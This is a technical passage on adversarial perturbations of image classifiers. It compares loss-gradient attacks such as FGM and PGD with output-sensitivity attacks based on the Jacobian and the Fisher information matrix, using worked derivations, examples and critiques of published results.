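Because $\|Jv\|_q$ is convex, the stretch never falls from one update to the next, but the method can stop well below the maximum. In the two-pixel example with an $L_\infty$ budget, suppose the attacker starts from (1, −1). The outputs move by (2, −2), multiplying by $J^\top$ gives (6, −2), and taking signs gives (1, −1) again. The method stops there, with a stretch of 2.83, although (1, 1) would give 4.47. Starting from several random vectors reduces this risk. The risk is negligible when $p = q = 2$, because the method then converges to the leading singular vector from almost every starting vector.

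The Jacobians of real networks are too large to store. At the first pooling layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the Jacobian for one image has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns, so storing it would take about 480 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Khrulkov and Oseledets worked with 64 images at once, whose Jacobians would take about 30 terabytes.

The power method needs only the products $Jv$ and $J^\top u$, however, and automatic differentiation can supply both:

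- For $J^\top u$, form the number $u^\top f(x)$ and take its gradient with respect to the image. This is one ordinary pass of backpropagation.
- For $Jv$, form the number $v^\top(J^\top u)$ and take its gradient with respect to $u$. Since $J^\top u$ is linear in $u$, the gradient is exactly $Jv$, whatever $u$ is.

One update for one image took about 0.06 seconds at a layer of VGG-19 on a GPU of the time, and a few dozen updates were enough.

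Khrulkov and Oseledets set $p = \infty$ and mostly $q = 10$, as a smooth substitute for $q = \infty$. They applied the method to hidden layers rather than the class scores, and stacked the Jacobians of many images to get one universal perturbation. They reasoned that a large disturbance in a hidden layer would probably change the prediction. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because later layers can shrink the disturbance or move it in a direction that does not change the ranking of the classes.

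Even at the last layer, a large change in the logits may leave the probabilities unchanged. If a change to the image raises all three logits of a network by 5, the logit vector moves by 8.7, but softmax gives the same probabilities. Part of a perturbation along the leading singular vector of the logit Jacobian can go into such a shift, where it has no effect on the probabilities. An attacker can avoid this by using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the probabilities change.

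### From the KL divergence to the Fisher information matrix

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, measure movement by the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions:

$$D(\delta) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(x)\,\ln\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x+\delta)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(x)\left[L(x+\delta, j) - L(x, j)\right]$$

The second form follows from $L(x,j) = -\ln p_j(x)$. The KL divergence is therefore the average rise in the loss over all labels, weighted by the probabilities the network gave to the clean image.

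Let $g_j = \nabla_x L(x,j)$ be the gradient of the loss for label $j$. Expanding $D$ to second order around the clean image gives

$$D(\delta) \approx \Big(\sum_j p_j g_j\Big)^{\!\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\Big(\sum_j p_j \nabla_x^2 L(x,j)\Big)\delta$$

The first-order term vanishes. Since $p_j g_j = -\nabla p_j$, the sum in it is minus the gradient of $\sum_j p_j$, which is always 1. In the second-order term, differentiating $-\ln p_j$ twice gives

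$$\nabla_x^2 L(x,j) = g_j g_j^\top - \frac{\nabla_x^2 p_j}{p_j}$$

After weighting by $p_j$ and adding up, the last part also vanishes, again because the probabilities sum to 1. What remains is

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\, g_j g_j^\top$$

This $G$ is the Fisher information matrix of the input. Statisticians normally compute the Fisher information for a model's parameters. Here the weights are fixed and the image takes the place of the parameters.

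To find the best $\delta$ of $L_2$ length $\epsilon$, write it as a combination of the eigenvectors of $G$, which are at right angles to each other. If $c_i$ is the share of its length along the $i$-th eigenvector, so that the squares of the $c_i$ sum to 1, then

$$\delta^\top G\,\delta = \epsilon^2\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2 \le \epsilon^2\lambda_1$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. Only a $\delta$ that lies entirely along the leading eigenvector reaches this bound (unless two eigenvalues tie for largest), and the KL divergence is then about $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$.

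The matrix has a close link to the Jacobian of the probabilities. Substituting $g_j = -\nabla p_j / p_j$ gives

$$\delta^\top G\,\delta = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{(\nabla p_j^\top\delta)^2}{p_j}$$

Each term is the squared change in one probability, divided by that probability, so a change in the probability of an unlikely class gets more weight than an equal change in that of a likely one. The leading eigenvector of $G$ is therefore the leading singular vector of the Jacobian after dividing each row by $\sqrt{p_j}$.

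Take the network that gave cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and suppose that only two pixels matter. Brightening the first moves probability from cat to dog at a rate of 0.3, and brightening the second moves it from dog to fox at a rate of 0.2. The matrix is then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & -0.20 \\ -0.20 & 0.53 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three attacks with an $L_2$ change of the same small length would choose different directions:

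| Attack | Direction | Rise in loss for "cat", per unit | Movement of the probabilities, per unit | $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ for length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Leading singular vector of $J$ | (0.91, −0.42) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Leading eigenvector of $G$ | (0.63, −0.78) | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

FGM leaves the second pixel unchanged because that pixel does not affect the cat probability. The Fisher attack changes the second pixel more than the first because it gives more weight to a drop in a class's probability when that probability is already small, and fox starts at only 0.10.

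Zhao and colleagues present a theorem that their perturbation is "optimal", but it shows little about fooling a network. The proof uses only the fact that the leading eigenvalue is greater than zero, so it would make every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue optimal too. The theorem also assumes that $JJ^\top$ is invertible, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities. But $JJ^\top$ is never invertible, because the rows of $J$ always sum to zero. The case for using the leading eigenvector depends on the bound above, which concerns the KL divergence for small changes.

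### The One Step Spectral Attack

Zhao and colleagues' One Step Spectral Attack (OSSA) computes the leading eigenvector of $G$ at the clean image and takes a single step along it.

For an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, $G$ has about 23 billion entries. OSSA avoids forming it by using the structure of the sum. Multiplying $G$ by a vector $v$ gives

$$Gv = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\,(g_j^\top v)\,g_j$$

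which needs only the $k$ gradients, one inner product for each, and a weighted sum. The complete attack is as follows:

1. Choose a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $Gv$ with the formula above and divide it by its length to get the new $v$.
3. Repeat step 2 until $v$ stops changing.
4. Scale $v$ to the perturbation budget and compute the loss for the correct label at $x + v$.
5. If the loss is no higher than at $x$, replace $v$ with $-v$.

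Power iteration works because each multiplication scales the part of $v$ along the leading eigenvector by a larger factor than the other parts. In the two-pixel example the eigenvalues are 0.70 and 0.29, so each step multiplies the ratio of the other part to the leading part by about 0.41. Starting from (1, 0), the first five steps give (0.91, −0.41), (0.78, −0.63), (0.70, −0.72), (0.66, −0.75) and (0.64, −0.77). Convergence is slow when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal.

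OSSA needs steps 4 and 5 because $v$ and $-v$ give the same value of $\delta^\top G\,\delta$, so power iteration may arrive at either, depending on where it starts. Usually one of them raises the loss for the correct label and the other makes the network more confident in it. In the example, (0.63, −0.78) lowers the probability of cat, while (−0.63, 0.78) raises it. OSSA therefore uses the correct label, but only to choose between the two directions. If the loss rises in both, OSSA keeps the one it tried first, even if the other would raise the loss more. Comparing the losses at $x + v$ and $x - v$ would fix this, but would require one more forward pass.

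The gradients take most of the time, since each class needs its own backward pass. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, Zhao and colleagues replaced the full sum with a random sample. They drew classes with the probabilities $p_j$, about 200 draws in all, and averaged $(g_j^\top v)\,g_j$ over the draws. They used the alias method, which prepares a lookup table so that each draw takes the same short time however many classes there are. These are their average times per image, in seconds:

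| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full eigendecomposition of $G$ | 1.49 | Intractable |
| Power iteration, all classes | 0.28 | 47.79 |
| Power iteration, sampled classes | 0.25 | 3.15 |

The Lanczos algorithm is related to power iteration. It is usually faster and can find several eigenvectors at once, but in tests on ImageNet it was slower, taking 7.23 seconds with sampling.

Zhao and colleagues found that sampling did not make the attack weaker. The average is correct in the long run, but when the network is confident, nearly all the draws are the predicted class. If that class has a probability of 0.999, all 200 draws in a set will be that class about 82% of the time. The update then reduces to $(g_c^\top v)\,g_c$, where $c$ is the predicted class, so the new $v$ points along or against the gradient of the loss for that class. On such images, the sampled OSSA is mostly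 FGM with much more computation, and we can learn little about the Fisher matrix from its success there.

### Replacing the large matrix with a small one

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, get the leading eigenvector without any iteration over images-sized vectors. Their method uses the fact that $G$ is a sum of only $k$ simple terms. Let $A$ be the matrix with $n$ rows and $k$ columns whose $j$-th column is $\sqrt{p_j}\,g_j$. Then

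$$G = AA^\top \;(n \times n), \qquad B = A^\top A \;(k \times k)$$

Suppose $w$ is an eigenvector of the small matrix, so that $Bw = \lambda w$, with $\lambda$ greater than zero. Multiplying both sides by $A$ gives

$$G(Aw) = AA^\top A w = A(Bw) = \lambda\,(Aw)$$

so $Aw$ is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. The attacker finds the leading eigenvector of $B$, multiplies it by $A$, and rescales the result. The argument is standard linear algebra and involves no approximation.

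For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values and ten classes, this replaces a matrix of 9.4 million entries with one of 100. Wei and colleagues give the following costs, written here with $n$ for the number of inputs and $k$ for the number of classes:

| | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing $G$ directly | $O(kn^2 + n^3)$ | $O(n^2)$ |
| Decomposing $B$ instead | $O(nk^2 + k^3)$ | $O(nk)$ |

With the CIFAR-10 numbers, and leaving out constant factors, the time falls from about 29 billion operations to about 308,000.

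The comparison overstates the saving in practice, because OSSA also avoids decomposing $G$ directly. With the $k$ gradients in memory, each step of its power iteration takes about $nk$ operations. The small-matrix method takes about $nk^2$ operations, equivalent to $k$ of these steps, so it needs less computation than a few dozen steps for ten classes but more for 1,000. Both methods also need all $k$ gradients (unless OSSA samples), and the table leaves out the work of computing them.

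The weighted gradients sum to zero, so the small matrix $B$ has at most $k - 1$ non-zero eigenvalues, and so does $G$. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at most nine independent input directions out of 3,072 change the probabilities, to the order of this approximation.

Wei and colleagues use the attack for adversarial training, with two differences from OSSA. They multiply the sign of each entry of the eigenvector by $\epsilon$ to fill an $L_\infty$ budget. But the eigenvector is the best direction under an $L_2$ budget, and its signs do not always give the best corner of the $L_\infty$ box. The generalised power method with $p = \infty$ and $q = 2$, applied to $A^\top$, would search for that corner directly. Their algorithm also does not check the loss, so it uses $v$ or $-v$ depending on which sign the eigenvalue routine returns. For small steps, this would sometimes produce training images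 that are easier to classify than the originals.

### Climbing the KL divergence without a label

An older method reaches the same eigenvector without computing a gradient for each class. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to make networks less sensitive to small input changes, including on unlabelled images. The method searches for the change within an $L_2$ budget that maximises $D(\delta)$, the same KL divergence that Zhao and colleagues later used, and trains the network to keep its prediction steady under that change.

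*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) gives a single formula for both this method and the usual loss-gradient attack. The attacker maximises the divergence between a reference distribution and the prediction $p(x+\delta)$. If the reference gives the correct label a probability of 1, the divergence is the ordinary loss, and one step along its gradient is FGM or FGSM. If the reference is the network's own prediction on the clean image, no label is needed. The method is called "virtual" because this prediction replaces the missing label.

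The KL divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and cannot be negative, so the clean image is a minimum of $D$ and the gradient there is zero. This means we can't maximise $D$ by following its gradient from the clean image, as FGSM does with the loss. In the example with the cat, the loss gradients for cat, dog and fox are (0.5, 0), (−1, 0.67) and (0, −2). Their sum, weighted by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is (0, 0).

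The method therefore starts a short distance away, at $\xi d$, where $d$ is a random vector of length 1 and $\xi$ is a small number. Near the clean image $D$ is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta$, whose gradient is $G\delta$, so

$$\nabla D(\xi d) \approx \xi\, G d$$

Dividing this gradient by its length gives the same result as one step of power iteration on $G$. The attacker can repeat the step with the new $d$, and then multiplies the final $d$ by $\epsilon$. Each repetition takes one forward and one backward pass, however many classes the network has, because backpropagation differentiates the weighted sum over classes in a single pass.

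Miyato and colleagues found that steps beyond the first changed their results little. It helps explain this that only a few directions matter. On CIFAR-10, a random vector has on average only about 0.3% of its squared length in the nine directions that $G$ does not reduce to zero. After one multiplication by $G$, the vector lies entirely within those nine, and mostly along the ones with large eigenvalues. But Miyato and colleagues were judging the networks they had trained, and a direction that is good enough for training may produce a much weaker attack than the strongest one.

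The derivation above suggests that Zhao and colleagues use the same matrix as the 2015 paper, although they say the two are different. Miyato and colleagues use the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ at the clean image, which is $G$. The methods differ in how they multiply by $G$. OSSA adds up separate gradients for the classes, while virtual adversarial training takes one gradient at a slightly displaced image.

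The methods also differ in how they choose the sign. Virtual adversarial training doesn't use labels, so it can't check which sign raises the loss, and the random start decides between $v$ and $-v$. This does little harm in training, where the aim is to keep the prediction steady in both directions. But an attacker using the method unchanged could push the image further into its correct class, and would need to try both signs.

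Wei and colleagues also tested an attack that avoids the zero gradient by adding a loss that uses the label. It starts from the clean image plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, then takes repeated signed gradient steps to increase the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence. The KL term contributes almost nothing to the gradient this close to the clean image, so the first step is nearly the same as FGSM's. The KL term affects the direction only after the cross-entropy loss has moved the image away from its starting point.

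## When the two approaches choose the same direction

FGM and the Fisher attack combine the input gradients of the logits in different ways. Writing both attacks in terms of these gradients shows when they choose the same direction. The identities and worked examples below are derivations, not published findings.

### A mean and a covariance

Let $w_k$ be the input gradient of logit $k$, let $y$ be the true class, and let $d_k = w_k - w_y$, so $d_y = 0$. The vector $d_k$ points in the direction that increases logit $k$ fastest relative to logit $y$, and its length is the rate of that increase.

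The loss for any label $j$ is $-z_j + \ln\sum_i e^{z_i}$, so its gradient is $g_j = \sum_i p_i w_i - w_j$. For the true label this becomes

$$g = \sum_k p_k d_k$$

and for any label $j$ it is $g_j = g - d_j$. Substituting this into the definition of the Fisher matrix gives

$$G = \sum_k p_k\,(g-d_k)(g-d_k)^\top = \sum_k p_k\, d_k d_k^\top - g g^\top$$

because the two cross terms each contribute $-gg^\top$ and the remaining term contributes $+gg^\top$.

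So, with the class probabilities as weights, $g$ is the mean of the vectors $d_k$ and $G$ is their covariance. The second result follows from Wei and colleagues' proof that $G$ is the covariance of the $w_k$, since subtracting the same vector from every point leaves a covariance unchanged.

The leading eigenvector of a covariance matrix is the direction in which the points spread out most. The mean of the points need not lie in that direction, so the two attacks agree only in special cases.

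### Two classes, or one dominant rival

With two classes there are only two points, 0 and $d$. If the wrong class has probability $q$, then

$$g = q\,d, \qquad G = q(1-q)\,d d^\top$$

Both $g$ and the leading eigenvector of $G$ lie along $d$, so the two attacks perturb the input along the same line. They move it in the same direction once OSSA has chosen the sign that raises the loss. They also agree under an $L_\infty$ budget, where both move every pixel by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its entry in $d$.

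The two approaches can choose different directions when sensitivity is measured with the Jacobian of the logits. Suppose an input has two pixels and the two logits have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). The leading singular vector is (1, 0), and moving along it raises both logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss gradient is perpendicular to that vector and points along the second pixel.

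With more than two classes, the attacks use nearly the same direction when one rival class is much more probable than the others. If rival $r$ has probability $q$ and the other rivals have almost none, then $g \approx q\,d_r$ and $G \approx q(1-q)\,d_r d_r^\top$. For example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and with $d_2 = (3, 0)$ and $d_3 = (0, 2)$, the loss gradient and the Fisher eigenvector are less than 2° apart.

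Whether a rival class dominates depends on its slope as well as its probability. Class $k$ contributes to $g$ in proportion to $p_k\|d_k\|$, but to $G$ in proportion to $p_k\|d_k\|^2$, so a steep but improbable class influences the Fisher eigenvector much more than the loss gradient. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, with $d_2 = (1, 0)$ and $d_3 = (0, 10)$. The image is almost on the boundary with class 2, and a step of 0.021 along the loss gradient crosses it. The Fisher eigenvector points almost straight along $d_3$, and a step in that direction changes the label only at a length of 0.392.

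### Two examples with three classes

In the next two examples, the logits are linear functions of two pixels, class 1 is the true class, and all lengths are $L_2$. A step $\delta$ raises the logit of class $k$ relative to that of class 1 by $d_k^\top\delta$, and the label changes when this increase reaches $\ln(p_1/p_k)$ for some $k \neq 1$. For a given $k$, the shortest step that achieves this increase has length $\ln(p_1/p_k)/\|d_k\|$ and points along $d_k$.

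**Example A.** The probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the logit gradients are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2). Both rivals have a gap of $\ln 3 = 1.099$. The identity gives

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & -0.24 \\ -0.24 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the leading eigenvector of $G$ is (0.964, −0.267). The shortest way out is along (1, 0), towards class 2. The loss gradient is 34° away from that direction because it spends part of the step on class 3. The Fisher eigenvector is only 15° away.

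**Example B.** The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the logit gradients are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−3, 0). That makes $d_2 = (-1, 2)$, with a gap of 0.693, and $d_3 = (-4, 0)$, with a gap of 1.792. Now

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} -0.7 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 & -0.18 \\ -0.18 & 0.84 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the leading eigenvector, with the sign that raises the loss, is (−0.961, 0.278). The nearest boundary is again the one with class 2, but class 3 has the steeper slope and pulls the Fisher eigenvector towards it. The eigenvector is 47° away from the shortest route, and the loss gradient is 23° away.

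These are the distances to a changed label, with the sign of each direction chosen to raise the loss:

| Direction of the step | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient (FGM) | 0.440 | 0.336 |
| Leading eigenvector of $G$ | 0.380 | 0.457 |
| Leading singular vector of the logit Jacobian | 0.366 | 0.448 |
| Straight to the nearest boundary | 0.366 | 0.310 |

The Fisher attack favours steep slopes, so it does better than FGM in A, where the steepest rival label is also the nearest. FGM does better in B, where the steepest rival is further away. Neither attack directly accounts for the gaps, and the direction that changes the output most may not be the shortest way to another label.

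The difference can be larger than in A. With the probabilities of A and $d_2 = (3, 1)$, $d_3 = (-3, 1)$, the first components of $d_2$ and $d_3$ cancel in the mean but add up in the covariance. The loss gradient is therefore at right angles to the Fisher eigenvector, and FGM needs a step three times as long as the step along the eigenvector (1.099 against 0.366).

The norm also matters. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, FGSM and the signs of the Fisher eigenvector change the label at the same distance in each example, 0.366 in A and 0.231 in B. No other perturbation changes the label at a smaller $L_\infty$ distance. With two pixels, the $L_\infty$ box has only four corners, so this tie is weak evidence about images with thousands of pixels.

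### The rise in the loss includes the KL divergence

If the logits are linear over the whole step, the loss for the true label rises by

$$L(x+\delta, y) - L(x,y) = -w_y^\top\delta + \ln\sum_k p_k e^{w_k^\top\delta}$$

The KL divergence $D(\delta)$ between the old and new predictions has the same logarithm in it, with $-\sum_k p_k w_k^\top\delta$ in front. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$L(x+\delta, y) - L(x,y) = g^\top\delta + D(\delta)$$

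FGM maximises the first term, and the Fisher attack maximises an approximation of the second. PGD is designed to maximise the true loss, and so the sum of the two terms. The first term grows in proportion to the length of the step and the second roughly with its square, so for very small steps the loss is highest along the loss gradient. As the step gets longer, the best direction usually shifts towards the Fisher eigenvector.

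This explains something odd in example B. Here are four steps of length 0.35:

| Step | Rise in loss | KL divergence | New probabilities | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the nearest boundary | 0.367 | 0.069 | 0.416, 0.455, 0.130 | 2 |
| FGM | 0.410 | 0.087 | 0.398, 0.410, 0.192 | 2 |
| Highest loss at this length | 0.414 | 0.095 | 0.397, 0.385, 0.218 | 1 |
| Fisher eigenvector | 0.401 | 0.108 | 0.402, 0.341, 0.257 | 1 |

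A single FGM step changes the network's prediction. If the attacker keeps increasing the loss, the step turns about 9° towards the Fisher eigenvector and the loss rises slightly further, but the prediction returns to class 1. Of the four steps, the most direct one to another label raises the loss least and has the smallest KL divergence.

In example A, FGM needs a perturbation of length 0.440 to change the label. An attack that finds the highest loss within its budget needs only 0.379, about the same as a perturbation along the Fisher eigenvector.

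### When projected gradient ascent becomes power iteration

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* contains a theorem that connects the two families more directly. It concerns projected gradient ascent, the procedure behind PGD, with an unusual loss:

$$\|f(x^*) - f(x)\|_q$$

Here $f$ gives the logits, $x$ is the clean image and $x^*$ is the perturbed one. This loss measures only how far the logits have moved and does not use a label, so an attack that maximises it is an output-sensitivity attack that uses PGD's optimisation procedure.

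With $L_2$ norms for both the budget and the logits, one step works as follows:

1. Run the perturbed image through the network and subtract the clean logits, which gives the logit change $u$.
2. Send $u$ back through the network to get $J^\top u$.
3. Move the image in that direction and project it back into the budget.

Suppose the network is exactly linear within the budget, and the previous step ended at $x + \epsilon v$. Then $u = \epsilon Jv$, and the new direction is proportional to $J^\top J v$. This is one step of power iteration on $J^\top J$, so repeated steps converge to the leading singular vector. For other norms, the same argument gives the generalised power method that Khrulkov and Oseledets used.

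The proof requires the network to be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the whole budget to fit inside the linear region around the image, so that the Jacobian is constant there. The step size must tend to infinity, so that each step discards the previous position and lands on the edge of the budget. Each of the two norms must be $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$.

The theorem also shows that, under these conditions, training on such perturbations makes the same updates as adding a penalty for the Jacobian's largest stretch at each training image. Neither procedure necessarily finds the true maximum. For an $L_\infty$ budget with the logit change measured in $L_2$, finding the maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. The problem is easy if the attacker instead measures only the largest change in any single logit. The attacker then finds the row of $J$ with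 the largest sum of absolute values and takes its signs, which amounts to an FGSM step on one logit.

The condition of an infinite step size matters least in practice when both norms are $L_2$. A finite step adds a multiple of $J^\top J v$ to $v$ instead of replacing $v$ with $J^\top J v$. For a fixed Jacobian, this still converges to the leading singular vector, but more slowly.

The restriction to one linear region is more serious, since perturbations of the usual size cross many regions. According to the paper, the correspondence still holds approximately wherever the Jacobian stays nearly constant. In its CIFAR-10 tests, adversarially trained networks were close to linear throughout the perturbation budget used in training, but an ordinary network was much less linear. The approximation is therefore least accurate for the undefended networks on which many attack comparisons rely. The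 paper leaves a proof that covers perturbations crossing regions to future work and calls it highly nontrivial.

Ordinary PGD falls outside the theorem for another reason, which is its loss. With cross-entropy, the vector sent back through the network is

$$u = p - e_y$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This vector depends on the current probabilities and the label. In power iteration, $u$ comes from the movement that the previous step produced, and that feedback is what turns the direction towards the leading singular vector.

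For a tiny budget inside one linear region, the probabilities, and therefore $p - e_y$, barely change. Every PGD step then has the same direction as the FGM step, so extra steps bring PGD no closer to the singular vector. In example A, the PGD direction and the singular vector would stay 34° apart.

For a somewhat larger budget, the gradient at the perturbed image is approximately

$$\nabla_x L(x+\delta, y) \approx g + G\delta$$

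if the logits are still linear. The second term is a power-iteration step on the Fisher matrix, and the first is a constant push along the loss gradient. Cross-entropy PGD is therefore partly a power method, but for $G$, not for $J^\top J$, and the constant push keeps it from settling on the eigenvector. In example B, with a length of 0.35, $\|G\delta\|$ is at most 0.51 while $\|g\|$ is 0.92, so the push is still the stronger of the two.

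This weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that FGM-based training fails against iterative attacks because FGM takes only one power-method step, which is too few to approximate the dominant singular vector. That explanation works for the logit-distance loss. With cross-entropy, more steps approach the singular vector only if something else, such as a change in the probabilities or the network's curvature, turns the gradient toward it. The paper reports that adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors, but if those perturbations came from cross-entropy, the theorem cannot fully explain the alignment.

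The logit-distance loss also has the sign problem that OSSA solves by checking the label. In examples A and B, a step along the singular vector with one of its two signs never changes the label, however long the step.

### One framework for classification and regression

*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* starts from the goal of changing the label. It defines the margin

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} f_k(x)$$

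where $c$ is the class that the network predicts for the clean image. The label changes exactly when the margin becomes negative. The attacker wants a negative margin and a small perturbation, and replaces the margin with its linear approximation to make the problem solvable.

The two demands can conflict, because the budget may be smaller than the estimated distance to the boundary ($m/\|\nabla m\|_2$ for an $L_2$ budget).

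The attacker can then keep one requirement and relax the other. A fixed-budget attack keeps the perturbation within the budget and makes the margin as low as possible, while one step of DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation that makes the margin negative. The two perturbations have the same direction and differ only in length.

Other attacks follow from changing the function or the way the attacker applies the formula:

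| Attack | Function the attack linearises | Repeated steps | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | No | No |
| BIM | Cross-entropy | Yes | No |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | Yes | Yes |
| DeepFool | Margin against the nearest rival | Yes | No |
| Targeted attacks | Margin against the target class | Yes | Yes |

The row for targeted attacks is a simplification. The targeted version of BIM, for example, uses cross-entropy and has no random start.

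Output-sensitivity attacks enter the framework through regression, where the network produces numbers instead of a class. Examples are autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and networks that colour black-and-white photographs. If $t$ is the correct output and the network is linear near $x$, the squared error rises by

$$2\,(f(x)-t)^\top J\delta + \|J\delta\|_2^2$$

Like the identity for cross-entropy, this has one term in the loss gradient and another that measures how far the output moves. The attacker usually doesn't know $t$ and assumes that the network is roughly right, so $f(x) \approx t$. The first term then disappears, and the attacker maximises $\|J\delta\|_2$.

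Under an $L_2$ budget, the solution is the leading singular vector, with either sign. Under an $L_1$ budget, the attacker changes only the pixel whose column in $J$ is longest. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the paper proposes a greedy shortcut. It sorts the pixels by the length of their columns, brightens the first by $\epsilon$, then brightens or darkens each later pixel by $\epsilon$, whichever makes the total movement larger. The shortcut is fast but isn't guaranteed to find the best combination of signs.

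Moving the output further is the attacker's goal in regression, but in classification it is only a substitute for changing the label. According to the paper, the largest output change may push an image away from the decision boundary and leave its label unchanged.

### The "pseudo-attack" objection

Wei and colleagues make the opposite criticism, about attacks on the loss. They call a perturbation a "pseudo-attack" if it raises the loss for the true label but leaves the predicted class unchanged. In their view, maximising cross-entropy lowers the probability of the true class without disturbing the rest of the distribution, so the classes can keep the same ranking. They propose attacking the whole distribution instead, either along the leading eigenvector of $G$ or by maximising the sum of cross-entropy and the KL divergence.

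The basic observation is correct, as example B shows. At length 0.35, the perturbation with the highest loss leaves the label at class 1, although perturbations of the same length with lower loss change it.

A loss between $\ln 2$ and $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of classes, doesn't determine whether the label has changed. Above $\ln k$, the true class has a probability below $1/k$, so some other class must have a higher one. Below $\ln 2$, the true class has more than half the probability, so the label cannot have changed. The range is empty for two classes, runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten, and runs from 0.69 to 6.91 for 1,000.

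The remedy is weaker than the diagnosis, because a large output change can also leave the label unchanged. In the table for example B, the step along the Fisher eigenvector has the largest KL divergence and raises the loss, but the prediction stays at class 1, so the step is a pseudo-attack by Wei and colleagues' definition.

The KL divergence also has no counterpart to the $\ln k$ threshold. If the probabilities go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.001 and 0.399, the KL divergence is 1.57, almost 15 times the largest value in that table, but the loss and the label stay the same. The divergence grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero.

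Cross-entropy also takes more account of the other classes than the objection implies. Its gradient is an average over all the rivals, and for linear logits the rise in loss already includes the full KL divergence. Adding another KL term, as in the combined attack, only doubles the weight on $D(\delta)$. In example B at length 0.35, the doubled weight turns the best step further towards the Fisher eigenvector, and the label stays at class 1.

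As evidence for pseudo-attacks, Wei and colleagues plot CIFAR-10 images before and after two attacks, using height to show the network's confidence in its predicted class. Many images perturbed with the Carlini-Wagner attack stay near the top, while those perturbed along the Fisher eigenvector drop sharply. But height shows confidence in whichever class the network now predicts, right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether an attack succeeded. A point near the top could be a failed attack or a confident mistake, and a point that has dropped could still have its original label. The Carlini-Wagner attack is also an odd choice for showing what is wrong with cross-entropy, because it uses a logit margin instead.

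The definition is also very broad because it includes every failed attack that raised the loss, even when the budget was too small for any method to succeed. Showing a weakness of loss maximisation would require images on which it fails but another attack succeeds within the same budget.

An attacker who only wants to change the label can avoid both problems with a margin loss, which becomes negative exactly when the prediction changes. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack use differences between logits. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, an iterative attack on the margin fooled more images than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

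A margin loss can still give a poor direction because it usually compares the true class with the highest-scoring rival class, which may not be the nearest one. DeepFool estimates the distance to every rival to avoid this. An attacker can also run a separate targeted attack toward each rival and keep the smallest successful change, which takes $k-1$ attacks per image.

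## Single-image experiments that compare the two kinds of attack

With made-up logits, the Fisher attack beat FGM in one example and lost to it in another. Only experiments can show which happens more often on trained networks, and few researchers have run them. The main evidence is one table in the 2018 paper that introduced OSSA.

### OSSA against FGM

Zhao and colleagues attacked three undefended networks: LeNet-5, a small digit classifier from the 1990s, on MNIST; VGG-16 with six of its convolutional layers removed, on CIFAR-10; and a pretrained ResNet-152 on ImageNet. For each image, they used a binary search to find the shortest $L_2$ step along the FGM direction that changed the prediction, and did the same for the OSSA direction.

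| Network | Mean smallest change, FGM | Mean smallest change, OSSA | Fooling rate, FGM | Fooling rate, OSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| Reduced VGG (CIFAR-10) | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

OSSA's steps were 15% shorter than FGM's on MNIST, 5% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 2% shorter on ImageNet. On some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images the search found no step that worked, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they handled those images in the averages. If they left those images out, OSSA's average covers more images than FGM's, probably including harder ones, and the table slightly understates OSSA's advantage.

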